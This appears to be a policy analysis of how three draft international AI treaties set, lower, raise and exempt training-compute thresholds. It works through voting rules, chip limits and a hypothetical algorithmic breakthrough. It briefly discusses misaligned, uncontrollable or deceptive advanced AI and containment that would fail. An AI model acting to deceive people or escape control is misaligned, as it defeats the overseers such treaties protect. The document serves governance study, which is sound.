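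A limit that changes only at fixed reviews is too loose or too strict in between. If reviews are yearly and the gain is 3 a year, a limit that is right on the day of one review is three times too loose by the eve of the next, because developers can get three times as much out of the same compute. A limit set to be right at the end of the year drops to 3.3 × 10^23 at once and is three times too strict on the first day. The geometric mean of the two limits, about 5.8 × 10^23, is too strict by a factor of 1.7 at the start of the year and too loose by the same factor at the end. With a review every three years, the same compromise is wrong by a factor of 5.2 at either end.

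Heim and Koessler's suggestion of revising thresholds every couple of months would work much better. In two months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 17% if efficiency improves threefold a year and by 26% if it improves sixfold, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of progress. But forty governments are unlikely to meet six times a year to vote on a new limit. A formula could lower the limit by 9% every month without a meeting. It would need a rule for training runs that are in progress when the limit changes, and the simplest is to apply the limit in force on the day the run starts.

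### Why the chip rule has to move too

The largest unmonitored cluster in the 2025 drafts, sixteen H100s, would need two years to reach the training limit. MIRI relies on this delay, arguing that a run of that length would be unprecedented and might be detected. If the parties lowered the limit to 10^23 FLOP, the same chips would reach it in 73 days, and a run of that length would not be unusual. The ban on post-training has this problem from the start, because its limit is already 10^23.

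For an illegal run to keep taking two years, the permitted number of chips has to fall by the same factor as the compute limit. The middle columns of this table show that number, and the last column shows what happens if it stays at sixteen chips while the limit falls sixfold a year.

| Years after the start | H100s allowed at g = 3 | H100s allowed at g = 6 | Time for sixteen H100s to reach the limit at g = 6 |
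|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 20 days |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 3 days |

The number of chips allowed falls below one after two and a half years at a gain of 3, and after about a year and a half at a gain of 6. At the historical rate, the cut to eight H100s that Scher and colleagues mention would offset less than eight months of progress.

There is no good solution to this within the chip rule. MIRI already doubts that inspectors can reliably monitor clusters of sixteen H100s, and smaller ones are harder to find. The drafters could accept that an illegal run might take less time, perhaps six months instead of two years, and rely more on whistleblowers and intelligence services to notice it within that time. At a gain of 3, this would delay the first cut in the number of chips by about fifteen months.

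The speed limits in the other proposals weaken in the same way, from a higher starting point. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Miotti's proposal would regulate clusters from 10^17 FLOP per second, or about a hundred H100s, and Aguirre's from 10^18, or about a thousand. Both would also regulate training from a total of 10^25 FLOP, which a cluster just under Miotti's speed limit would take 3.2 years to perform and one just under Aguirre's would take 116 days. After three years of threefold annual gains, the equivalent total would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the two clusters would reach it in 43 days and about four days.

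One advantage of a schedule for the chip rule is that it warns owners before the limit drops. If the treaty stated that the limit would fall to eight in the second year, owners could plan for it, and chip sellers could tell buyers when their purchases would come under monitoring.

### The case for letting inaction tighten the limit

If a deadlock leaves a compute threshold unchanged, developers can legally build more capable AI as algorithms improve. Under a schedule, the threshold would keep falling during a deadlock. For example, if the Coalition draft cut its ban threshold threefold each year unless the Council decided otherwise, an empty post in Washington or a trade dispute with Beijing would not stop the reductions.

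MIRI's argument for low starting numbers also supports a schedule for lowering the limit. It compares negotiators to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and concludes that the driver should brake. A limit that loosens by default would do the opposite, allowing more compute without anyone deciding to. The comparison leaves out the benefits of further AI development, which MIRI acknowledges elsewhere when it writes that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table".

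Someone must be able to stop the schedule, and its strength depends on how hard it is to stop. In the ISIA draft, a majority of the Council could stop it, which takes eight votes if all fifteen members take part. That seems a reasonable safeguard, because eight governments would have to vote openly for a looser limit. In the Coalition draft, requiring consensus to stop a cut would let either government keep the limit falling over the other's objections, even if neither still saw any danger in the models concerned, and few governments would sign a treaty with that rule. If either government could stop a cut alone, a determined opponent could block it as easily as under the ordinary procedure, but cuts would still take effect if neither government acted. This weaker rule is probably the one the governments could agree on, and it could require a government that stops a cut to publish its reasons.

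### The case against a fixed rate

A schedule must set a rate for lowering the limit, and nobody knows the right one. The next table shows the effect of choosing the wrong rate. Each entry is the amount of compute that would have been needed in the treaty's first year to match the largest run allowed three years after the start. An entry of 10^24 means that the limit is exactly as strict as it was at the start.

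| True yearly gain | Limit stays at 10^24 | Limit halves every year | Limit falls threefold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |

Even a badly chosen schedule does far better than a fixed limit if progress is fast, but if progress stops, three threefold cuts would leave developers with a twenty-seventh of the compute they started with, for no gain in safety. A schedule based on the average rate of progress would also miss a sudden advance as completely as a fixed limit does, so the emergency powers in the 2025 drafts would still be necessary.

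Both 2025 drafts are meant to stop progress in training methods. Supervised runs under the Coalition draft may use only approved methods, which MIRI expects to be those from before the agreement. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP in the third year would then produce roughly the same model as in the first year. Lowering the ban threshold to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would make legal models worse every year, but it would do little to restrain anyone training in secret with better methods, because they would ignore the threshold anyway.

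Under the Coalition draft, the danger is in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody inspects. MIRI calls it a gamble that illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence. Automatic cuts would therefore help most if they applied to the Monitored Threshold and the chip rule, while the ban's threshold could stay the same until evidence showed that approved methods had improved. The ISIA draft has no list of approved methods, so new methods are more likely to enter its supervised runs, and its ban threshold would need to fall too. The 2023 treaty doesn't restrict research, so the full historical rate is the natural starting point for its cuts.

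An automatic schedule is also easier to defend for an oversight threshold than for a ban, because errors do less harm. If the limit falls faster than progress warrants, an oversight threshold makes some developers file reports on harmless models, while a ban makes those models illegal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends treating a training compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

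Tying the cuts to measured progress would avoid having to guess the rate. The technical body would publish an estimate of g each year, and the limit would fall by that factor without a vote. Governments would then fight over the estimate, and the staff who produced it would have more power than most of the delegates. The estimate would also be least reliable while algorithms and data were still improving, which is when the limit would most need to fall. MIRI notes that forecasts from scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data, and that solid predictions might become possible only if the restrictions had effectively stopped progress in both. Bounding the annual cut, say between a third and five-sixths, would limit the damage from an estimate that was wrong or skewed by interested parties, though a minimum cut makes sense only for limits that have to fall whether or not legal methods improve.

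Any of these rules needs a base date. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. If the yearly threefold cuts began only then, the limit would not account for progress made in the meantime. After two years of threefold yearly gains, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 when the drafters chose the number, or what took 3.6 × 10^25 if the gains were sixfold. Counting the threefold cuts from the date of the draft would instead start the treaty's limit at about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after a two-year delay.

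A schedule also needs a floor. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades. After ten years of annual threefold cuts, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100 performs in under five hours. Well before then, the treaty would have to rely on its research restrictions, because inspectors could not find every machine able to exceed the limit.

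## Raising the limit, exempting projects and ending the ban

The clauses that let a body lower a threshold also let it raise one, because no draft fixes the direction of a change. Raising the limit too far is harder to undo than cutting it too far, because somebody may train a dangerous model before the council corrects the error, and lowering the limit again does not remove the model. Developers held back by too low a limit lose time but can resume once it is corrected. A careful treaty would therefore require more votes, or better evidence, for loosening the limit than for tightening it, but the drafts mostly require the same for both.

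| Act | 2023 compute-cap treaty | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the general limit | Every party, until an agency exists | Majority of Council members voting | Technical body, unless either government vetoes |
| Raise the general limit | The same | The same | The same |
| Exempt a project | No provision | Two-thirds of the Council | Technical body, unless either government vetoes |
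| End the ban on superintelligence | Amendment, binding only states that accept it | Amendment accepted by every party | Amendment agreed by the United States and China |

### The two-thirds rule in the ISIA draft

Article IV of If Anyone Builds It lets the Executive Council exempt specific activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the Director-General considers them safe. An exemption can allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval. Granting one requires a "two thirds majority vote of the Executive Council", which could mean two-thirds of the votes cast or ten of the fifteen members. Setting a new general limit requires only a majority of those voting.

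| Members voting | Votes to change the general limit | Votes to exempt, if two-thirds of votes cast | Votes to exempt, if two-thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 (with 4 abstaining) | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Members who lack the votes to exempt a project can raise the general limit instead, which takes fewer votes. If nine members want to let a medical company train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and six object, the exemption fails because it needs ten votes. The Director-General can then propose raising the general limit to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which passes by nine votes to six.

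Raising the limit would allow the company's run and give every other developer the same permission. Supervision would also be weaker than under an exemption, because Article IV(2) requires reports only for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. On a literal reading, nobody would have to report a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The main safeguard is the Director-General, who has to propose any new limit and whom a bare majority cannot dismiss. But a cooperative Director-General could propose the higher limit without making any finding about safety. The six losing states could complain under Article XI, but unresolved disputes go to the Council, where the same nine states have a majority. They could also argue that the increase is a "fundamental revision", which needs every party's acceptance. That argument would be strong if the new limit were 10^27 FLOP but weak if it were 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

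Requiring a two-thirds vote for any increase in the limit and a simple majority for cuts would close this route. But eight members could then impose a cut that would take ten to reverse. Letting a simple majority reverse a cut during its first year would partly solve this.

Another clause could reward a developer for breaking the limit. A government that discovers a run above the threshold must halt and report it, but the run may resume with the agency's approval. Article IV does not specify who in the agency gives that approval, by what vote or on what finding. The clause is probably meant for accidental overruns, but a company without an exemption could start its run anyway and then apply to finish it. The Coalition draft has the same clause, except that its technical body gives the approval. Both drafts should require a resumed run to meet the conditions for an exemption.

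Under either 2025 draft, the Director-General could also use the emergency power to raise the limit. If a state outside the treaty seemed close to building a powerful system, for example, the Director-General could cite the security risk and raise the limit to 10^25 FLOP so that members could build a defence. About 3,900 H100s could finish a training run of that size within the thirty days before the change lapsed, and the model would still exist after the old limit returned. Allowing emergency changes only to lower the limit would prevent this, and the Director-General could still respond to sudden advances in training methods.

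### Exemptions in the Coalition draft

Scher and colleagues let the technical body exempt activities, subject to a veto by either government. Either government can also veto changes to the general limit, so a project's supporters can't avoid the veto by seeking a higher limit instead of an exemption. On the likelier reading of the veto rule, an exemption stands unless a government objects, so a distracted administration could let through a run of 10^26 FLOP.

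An exempted run could still use only whitelisted methods, and inspectors from either government could refuse to approve it.

Neither 2025 draft gives the Director-General much of a standard for judging exemptions. The activity must be safe, but the articles do not define safety, require tests or cap the size of an exempted run. They also exempt activities rather than models, although the danger comes from the models. A developer could train a general-purpose model on a huge amount of text, adapt it to read medical scans and describe the whole run as medical technology. An exemption could specify the largest permitted run, the training data and the tests that the finished model must pass.

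The hardest case would be a request to train a large model to do alignment research. Some AI companies hope to automate this work, but Scher and colleagues call relying on that plan an "irresponsible gamble". Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be misaligned and uncontrollable. The exemption clause would still allow such a training run if the Director-General judged it safe and neither government objected.

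### Lifting the limit on "compelling evidence"

Article VI of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is the only article in the three texts that sets a test for removing a compute limit altogether. Under it, the future agency may lift the Moratorium Threshold if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

Under Article VI, the agency judges the evidence about its own abilities. Under the treaty's broader preamble, such systems should be created only once "the international community" is confident that people can control them and that the necessary governance is in place. Article VI requires neither the wider community's confidence nor the governance. *Taking control*, the companion policy paper, would require both researchers and world leaders to have the evidence. Negotiators could restore this wider judgment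 by requiring the yearly conference to confirm the agency's finding.

The companion paper also gives examples of possible evidence. Developers of risky systems might have to show that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that defeating its safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. For comparison, the paper cites the American nuclear regulator, which limits the extra cancer risk near a reactor to 0.1%. But it says that AI experts do not know how to show affirmatively that a system is safe. A strict agency would therefore have had to keep the limit in place in 2023, while a lenient one could have accepted almost any evidence as compelling.

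The agency can avoid the test by raising the threshold instead of lifting it, because the same paragraph makes the agency responsible for "adjusting" both thresholds and sets no standard for doing so. Raising the threshold from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP would free nearly every developer from the limit without requiring compelling evidence.

If the agency proved that it could build superintelligence safely, lifting the compute threshold would let companies train models of any size below human level, but superintelligence would stay illegal. Article II of the 2023 treaty separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever their compute, and Article VI does not let the agency end that ban. The parties would have to amend the treaty, and any state that declined the amendment could insist on the old ban. This makes the treaty hard to end, perhaps unintentionally.

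### When the Coalition's ban would end

The Coalition's agreement has unlimited duration, but its drafters intend it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- an alignment research field that has solved problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
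- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. Scher and colleagues describe the details as open to debate, and all of this appears in their commentary, not in the treaty's articles. The closest the treaty text comes to a condition is the preamble's phrase about preventing superintelligence "under present conditions".

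The United States and China could therefore end the ban by agreeing to an amendment, even if none of the conditions were met. They also have the most to gain from building superintelligence first. Every other state would have to accept the result or begin a year-long withdrawal and lose its large chip clusters. The drafters foresee leaders weighing the danger that a secret project succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. In that situation, they would end the ban out of fear, before anyone had solved alignment.

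The ISIA draft has the opposite problem. Article I bans superintelligence outright and can be changed only by an amendment that every party accepts, so one state could keep the ban in place after the danger had passed. However, a majority of the Council could raise the training limit so far that it no longer stopped anyone. Under the draft, a developer who exceeds the limit without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and that presumption would no longer apply to anyone either. To stop a model before it was trained, inspectors would then have to show that it could destroy humanity.

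Writing the four conditions into the articles would help, but they need work before a council could apply them. They give no way to measure "consensus". Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI outperforms people at all tasks. Repeating that survey every year would give a rough measure, although falling concern would not prove that the methods worked.

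While the ban lasted, researchers could build up the alignment record only on older models or models within the limit. Yet Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people could not recover from a failure. Even a perfect record on weak models would then be poor evidence about superintelligence. Better evidence would require someone to train somewhat stronger models while the limit still bound everyone else.

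### A consortium above the limit

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that only MAGIC, the international laboratory that would also set the thresholds in *Taking control*, be allowed to train above a compute limit, and suggested 10^24 FLOP as the limit for everyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual work. MAGIC's researchers would undergo background checks and work in strict secrecy at a facility cut off from the internet, and member states would share the benefits. The 2023 treaty has no such exemption, although Miotti helped write both documents.

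In public comments on that treaty, a reader called an exemption a very bad idea and welcomed its absence. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, whether in a company, an army or an international consortium. Guards and isolated networks would not contain a system that people could not control. The commenter also saw a dilemma in where to set the limit. If crossing it is certainly safe, every country will want to cross it for its own important projects, and if crossing it might be fatal, MAGIC must not cross it either. A rule with no exceptions would also be easier to defend in public than one that left the danger to a favoured group.

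Scher and colleagues take a similar view of international projects in general, arguing that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI.

The best defence of the exemption is that the danger depends partly on how a project proceeds. MAGIC would begin by trying to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones such as GPT-4. It would move on slowly if that worked, and stop and wait for new evidence if it didn't. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so MAGIC could exceed the limit tenfold in its early work without producing anything more capable than what the public already used. The limit includes a buffer for better methods and for cheating, and one careful project inside the buffer is less dangerous than hundreds of hurried ones. A monopoly would also remove the commercial pressure on developers not to slow down.

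That reply resolves the dilemma only for models no more capable than existing ones. With more capable models, nobody could be sure that the next step was safe, and the commenter's objection applies in full. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs and that a technique invented at MAGIC could, if it leaked, make the largest models elsewhere much more capable. The early work may not need an exemption, because the 2025 drafts would let researchers go on studying models from before the treaty, including freely downloadable ones trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

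Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours giving a coalition of democratic countries a monopoly on developing AGI, because this would reduce racing and leave room to pause, even if only for a few months at a time. But the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would eventually build superintelligence, so it matters who could stop it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Decisions on deployment, on releasing model weights and on the goals given to the AI would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

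Forethought's list of major decisions does not mention starting a larger run or pausing one. If those count as ordinary decisions, one government could continue even if all its partners wanted to stop. According to the note, such a project could also concentrate power, and excluding China could lead to racing or conflict, which the monopoly is supposed to prevent.

The MAGIC paper does not specify who decides that a model is provably safe, or who could order the work to stop. Without such a rule, the promise to stop depends on the good intentions of the people who most want to continue. A treaty could make an exemption more credible by granting it in steps, each allowing perhaps three times the compute of the last. Governments and reviewers with no part in the research would have to approve each step before the limit rose. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would take five approvals. The commenter's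 objection would still apply at each step, but someone other than the builders would have to answer it.

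## One sudden advance taken through each draft, and what the texts leave unsaid

A hypothetical case shows what the three treaty texts leave unanswered. A company discovers a training method that needs 7.2 times less compute for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a gain of that size for the transformer. With the new method, a run of about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP can match a run at the 10^24 limit with the old one.

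Meanwhile, a second developer is halfway through a lawful run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP with the old method. Its 100 H100s need another 29 days at the speed Scher and colleagues consider realistic. Day 0, when the first company realises what it has found, falls just after a yearly conference of the parties.

### How large a cut to make

Whoever lowers the limit on day 0 has to guess the gain. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 103 transformers and 127 language models of other designs, and calculated how much more compute the other designs would need to match the transformers. The figure of 7.2 is their median, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They warn that their method cannot reliably measure single innovations and that experiments would measure them better.

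The gain may also depend on the size of the run. Extrapolating from experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that moving from the LSTM, an older design, to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Gain | Basis | Limit equivalent to 10^24 (FLOP) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Low end of the interval in Ho and colleagues | 3.0 × 10^23 | 221 days |
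| 7.2 | Their median | 1.4 × 10^23 | 101 days |
| 45.7 | High end of their interval | 2.2 × 10^22 | 16 days |
| 352 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2 days |

In the last row, the equivalent limit is below the 10^22 FLOP at which supervision starts in the 2025 drafts, so lowering the ban alone would achieve little. Testing the method on two small runs would take about two weeks, but those runs could understate the gain at 10^24 FLOP if the gain grows with scale. A full-scale test would need an exemption from the ban. The rest of the case assumes that the gain is 7.2 and that the Director-General picks the matching limit.

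### The first year under each text

The table cites the article each step relies on. Its last two columns show the outcome under the Coalition draft if both governments accept the cut and if one vetoes it.

| Day | 2023 compute-cap treaty | ISIA draft | Coalition draft, no veto | Coalition draft, one veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Limit stays at 10^24 (Art. II). It is doubtful that anyone must report the method (Art. VIII) | Company reports the method (Art. IX). Director-General cuts the limit to 1.4 × 10^23 (Art. III) | Same as the ISIA draft (Arts. III, IX) | Same as the ISIA draft (Arts. III, IX) |
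| 1 | Run continues under national safeguards (Art. II) unless its government stops it (Arts. IV, XI) | Run halts, on a literal reading (Art. IV). Council can vote after 24 hours (Art. III) | Run halts, on a literal reading (Art. IV) | One government vetoes the cut, which ends now or on day 30 (Art. III, unclear) |
| 30 | Run ended on day 29, and the model is legal (Art. II) | Cut stays if a majority of those voting approve (Art. III) | Both governments approve, and the cut stays (Art. III) | Limit is 10^24 again (Art. III). Run may need approval to resume (Art. IV) |
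| 365 | Conference reviews the limit, with no voting rule (Arts. III, X) | Limit stays at 1.4 × 10^23 if the Council approved it (Art. III) | Limit stays at 1.4 × 10^23 (Art. III) | Limit stays at 10^24 (Art. II). Inspectors can refuse single runs (Art. IV) |

The first problem with *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is that it may not require anyone to report the discovery. The reporting duty in Article VIII covers dangerous AI development and dangerous capabilities, and a method for training with less compute is not clearly either one. Article I's definition of "algorithmic improvement" fits the discovery exactly, but no other article uses the term. Adding it to the reporting duty would be an easy fix.

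Even if the company told everyone, the limit would stay at 10^24 FLOP for a year unless the parties called an extra meeting and unanimously agreed to lower it. Another hundred H100s could finish three runs of 10^24 FLOP with the new method before the next conference. Each would match a run of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method, more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. If training methods also improved at their historical rate during the year, the limit would need to be about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP on day 365 to be as strict as it was originally, so a unanimous vote for 1.4 × 10^23 would then set it three times too high.

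The delegates might not consider the oversight threshold, because under Article III they review only the Moratorium Threshold, although under Article X they "discuss" changes to both. In the meantime, a developer could use the new method for a run just under 10^21 FLOP, with no safeguards, and match the results of a 7 × 10^21 FLOP run using the old method.

Under the Coalition draft, cutting the ban's threshold is probably the wrong response because, as with automatic cuts, the Whitelist already keeps the new method out of supervised runs. The cut would stop the second developer's run, even though the discovery would not change the model that run produces. Meanwhile, sixteen H100s could use the new method in a week-long run of just under 10^22 FLOP and match an old run of 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

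A better order would ban research on the method and lower the Monitored Threshold to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s reach in a day. The lower threshold would burden many small laboratories with having to report their work. The ban would also be incomplete, because Article VIII forbids doing, funding, teaching or publishing Banned Research but does not clearly forbid training a small model with a method that somebody else has leaked.

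Under the Coalition draft, a veto therefore does less harm than it first seems to, provided that the Whitelist holds and the governments accept the lower Monitored Threshold. The ISIA draft has no whitelist. If its Council lets the cut lapse, only the research ban and the agency's reviews could keep the new method out of a declared run of 10^24 FLOP.

### The run that was lawful the day before

By day 0 the second developer has performed 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the new limit. Neither 2025 draft has a rule for runs under way that exceed a newly lowered limit. The closest provision is the clause in Article IV that requires a government that "discovers" a run above the thresholds to report and halt it. That clause probably doesn't apply here, because the government itself reported the run before it started. If it does apply, the run needs approval to resume, even after the cut has lapsed.

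Continuing could be worse for the developer. Article II of both drafts presumes that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the limits without explicit authorisation from the technical body. In the ISIA draft, a run can be approved by 30 days of silence, which is not explicit authorisation. In the Coalition draft, the written approval comes from American and Chinese inspectors, who represent their governments, not the technical body. A developer with every required approval could therefore fall under the presumption overnight. Article XII allows other states to act against projects that aim at superintelligence, by sabotage or, as a last resort, by force. Few governments would do that on day 1, but a hostile one could cite Article XII as justification.

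The developer may also want to switch methods halfway through a run. If the gains add up, the second half would be equivalent to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training with the old method, and the finished model would match one trained entirely with the old method on about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under both 2025 drafts, the technical body approves a set of "small modifications" to a run in advance, which presumably would not include a new training method. The 2023 treaty has no such check, so the switch would be legal.

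The developer could also get around the cut by splitting the run, because the separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to each run. It could declare its half-trained model finished and do the remaining 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP as three post-training runs of about 8 × 10^22 each. Reviewers could refuse these runs if they noticed the pattern, but no clause requires counting the three together.

### Models from before the cut

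The 2023 treaty bans developing, possessing or using systems above the Moratorium Threshold. The second developer's model is legal when its training run ends on day 29. If the conference cuts the limit to 1.4 × 10^23 on day 365, every copy becomes illegal, along with every older model trained above the new limit. The starting limit already outlaws the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues count above 10^24 FLOP.

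Governments have a reason to vote against any cut to the threshold, because it would outlaw software that their own companies use daily. An exception for older models would remove that reason. But it would also protect a dangerous model trained with the new method just before the cut, so the exception should cover only models that pass a safety test.

The 2025 drafts ban only training above the limit, so finished models stay legal however low the limit later falls. If an emergency cut lapses on day 30 and the Council approves it on day 35, a developer with 2,500 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in the five days between and legally keep the model. Neither draft settles whether the late approval would revive the cut.

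### Notice, objections and reversal

No text requires anyone to tell developers about a new limit. A day's delay would let a developer with 100 H100s add only about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, but one with 10,000 would go from zero to past the new limit in four hours, so it could break the limit before its government had read the order. A short grace period starting when the developer receives notice would be compatible with an emergency cut, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's wait of 180 days from the announcement would defeat the cut's purpose.

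Under the 2025 drafts, a state that thinks the cut is a mistake has no clear way to object. Article XI lets any party raise concerns about how the treaty is working, but its procedure is written for complaints against another state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The article sets no deadline for the Director-General. A state outside the Council could ask the Council for help, but the Council would be reviewing a change it may have approved.

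Withdrawal takes too long to serve as an objection. A state that gave notice on day 0 would remain bound for a year under the 2025 drafts and for six months under the 2023 treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that parties have time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement starts building one. In this case, four months' notice would let a state keep the new method and be free to use it at full scale by about day 120. The twelve months in the 2025 drafts, with the duty to give up large chip clusters, suit a sudden advance better.

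A party could also try to withdraw under general treaty law, but would probably fail. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes, lets a state cite a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. Article III of the 2023 treaty recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, so a party could argue only that nobody foresaw so large a jump.

The cut could also turn out to be too deep. If tests showed a gain of 3.3, the limit should have been 3.0 × 10^23, more than twice the figure chosen on day 0, but no clause requires the Director-General to correct it. Finke calls a rule for raising a limit a relaxation condition. Finke's first criterion for judging one is how accurately it tracks the risk, and the others are how far it respects sovereignty, how easily states can verify it and whether earlier treaties have used it. A condition based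 on a measured gain would do well on verification, because others could repeat the test.

It would be less accurate if developers supplied the measurements. Finke warns that companies with a stake in AI will work to satisfy a relaxation condition regardless of its purpose. A company could deliberately train a poor model with the new method to make the gain look small, so officials should do the test runs themselves.

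### Gaps that the drafters acknowledge

The drafters of the 2025 texts acknowledge many of the gaps. They call their numbers guesses, and Scher and colleagues write that the thresholds "can and should be revisited" after the early draft stage. In a footnote, *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that its limit of sixteen H100s is twice the number it describes as clearly safe, though the drafters think sixteen is probably still safe for some time.

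They also leave annexes unwritten, and bracketed notes in the articles mark the gaps. The missing annexes include those on the definition of an AI chip, the monitoring of chip factories and the first rules for monitoring supervised runs. The rules for supervised runs matter most here, because a new method that a developer did not report might first show up in one of those runs.

Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and that even five days may be too long for a state to answer a complaint. They consider whether FLOP is the right measure to be beyond the scope of their paper. The 2023 treaty explicitly leaves the agency and a protocol for independent evaluators to later talks. The proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that set no threshold are mainly about verification and are not complete agreements.

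### Gaps that they do not mention

The drafters do not discuss the points in the next table. The wording in the last column is only a starting point.

| Open point | Texts | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at the yearly conference | 2023 treaty | The conference adopts a threshold by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. It binds every party thirty days later. |
| Who acts before the agency exists | 2023 treaty | The Depositary convenes the parties within fourteen days of a request by any party. |
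| Oversight threshold | 2023 treaty, ISIA draft | The regular procedure for changing the ban's threshold also covers the oversight threshold. |
| Repeating a thirty-day change | Both 2025 drafts | The Director-General may not repeat a lapsed change within a year without new test results. |
| Raising a limit in an emergency | Both 2025 drafts | An emergency change may only make a limit stricter. |
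| Late approval | Both 2025 drafts | The Council votes before the thirtieth day. Later approval counts as a new change. |
| Runs under way | All three | A run that was lawful when it began may finish with its original method, unless the authorities find it dangerous. |
| Runs split into parts | Both 2025 drafts | Successive post-training runs on one model count as a single run. |
| Older models | 2023 treaty | A system that complied with the limit during training stays legal if it passes a safety test. |
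| Leaked methods | Both 2025 drafts | Nobody may train a model of any size with a banned method. |
| Notice to developers | All three | Governments inform developers within 24 hours. No penalty applies to training before a developer receives notice. |
| A state's right to object | Both 2025 drafts | Any party may submit evidence against a change within ten days. The technical body replies within five, and the change stays in force meanwhile. |
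| Correcting a cut | Both 2025 drafts | Once officials have measured the gain, the Director-General proposes the matching limit within thirty days. |

The 2023 treaty names the Secretary-General of the United Nations as its Depositary, the official who receives ratifications and notices of withdrawal. Calling a meeting at the request of any party that wanted the limit cut would be a modest addition to that job. The two-thirds vote would be a bigger commitment, because states would be accepting in advance that they could be outvoted, and the largest AI powers might refuse to join on those terms. A rule that also required the votes of the states with the most AI chips would be easier for them to accept, though it would give each of them a veto.

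Both 2025 drafts leave a loophole for repeated emergency changes. A change needs the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days, but no clause stops the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. Thirteen orders in a row would keep the limit at 1.4 × 10^23 for the whole year without a vote. This literal reading is probably wrong, because it would make the approval rule pointless, but a government that wanted the cut to last would have good reason to accept it.

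The exception for runs under way would also need a limit. If approved runs could always finish, a developer that expected a cut could collect approvals and start several large runs a few hours before it. Protecting only runs that had already used, say, a quarter of their declared compute would prevent most of this. The second developer, halfway through its run on day 0, could still finish.
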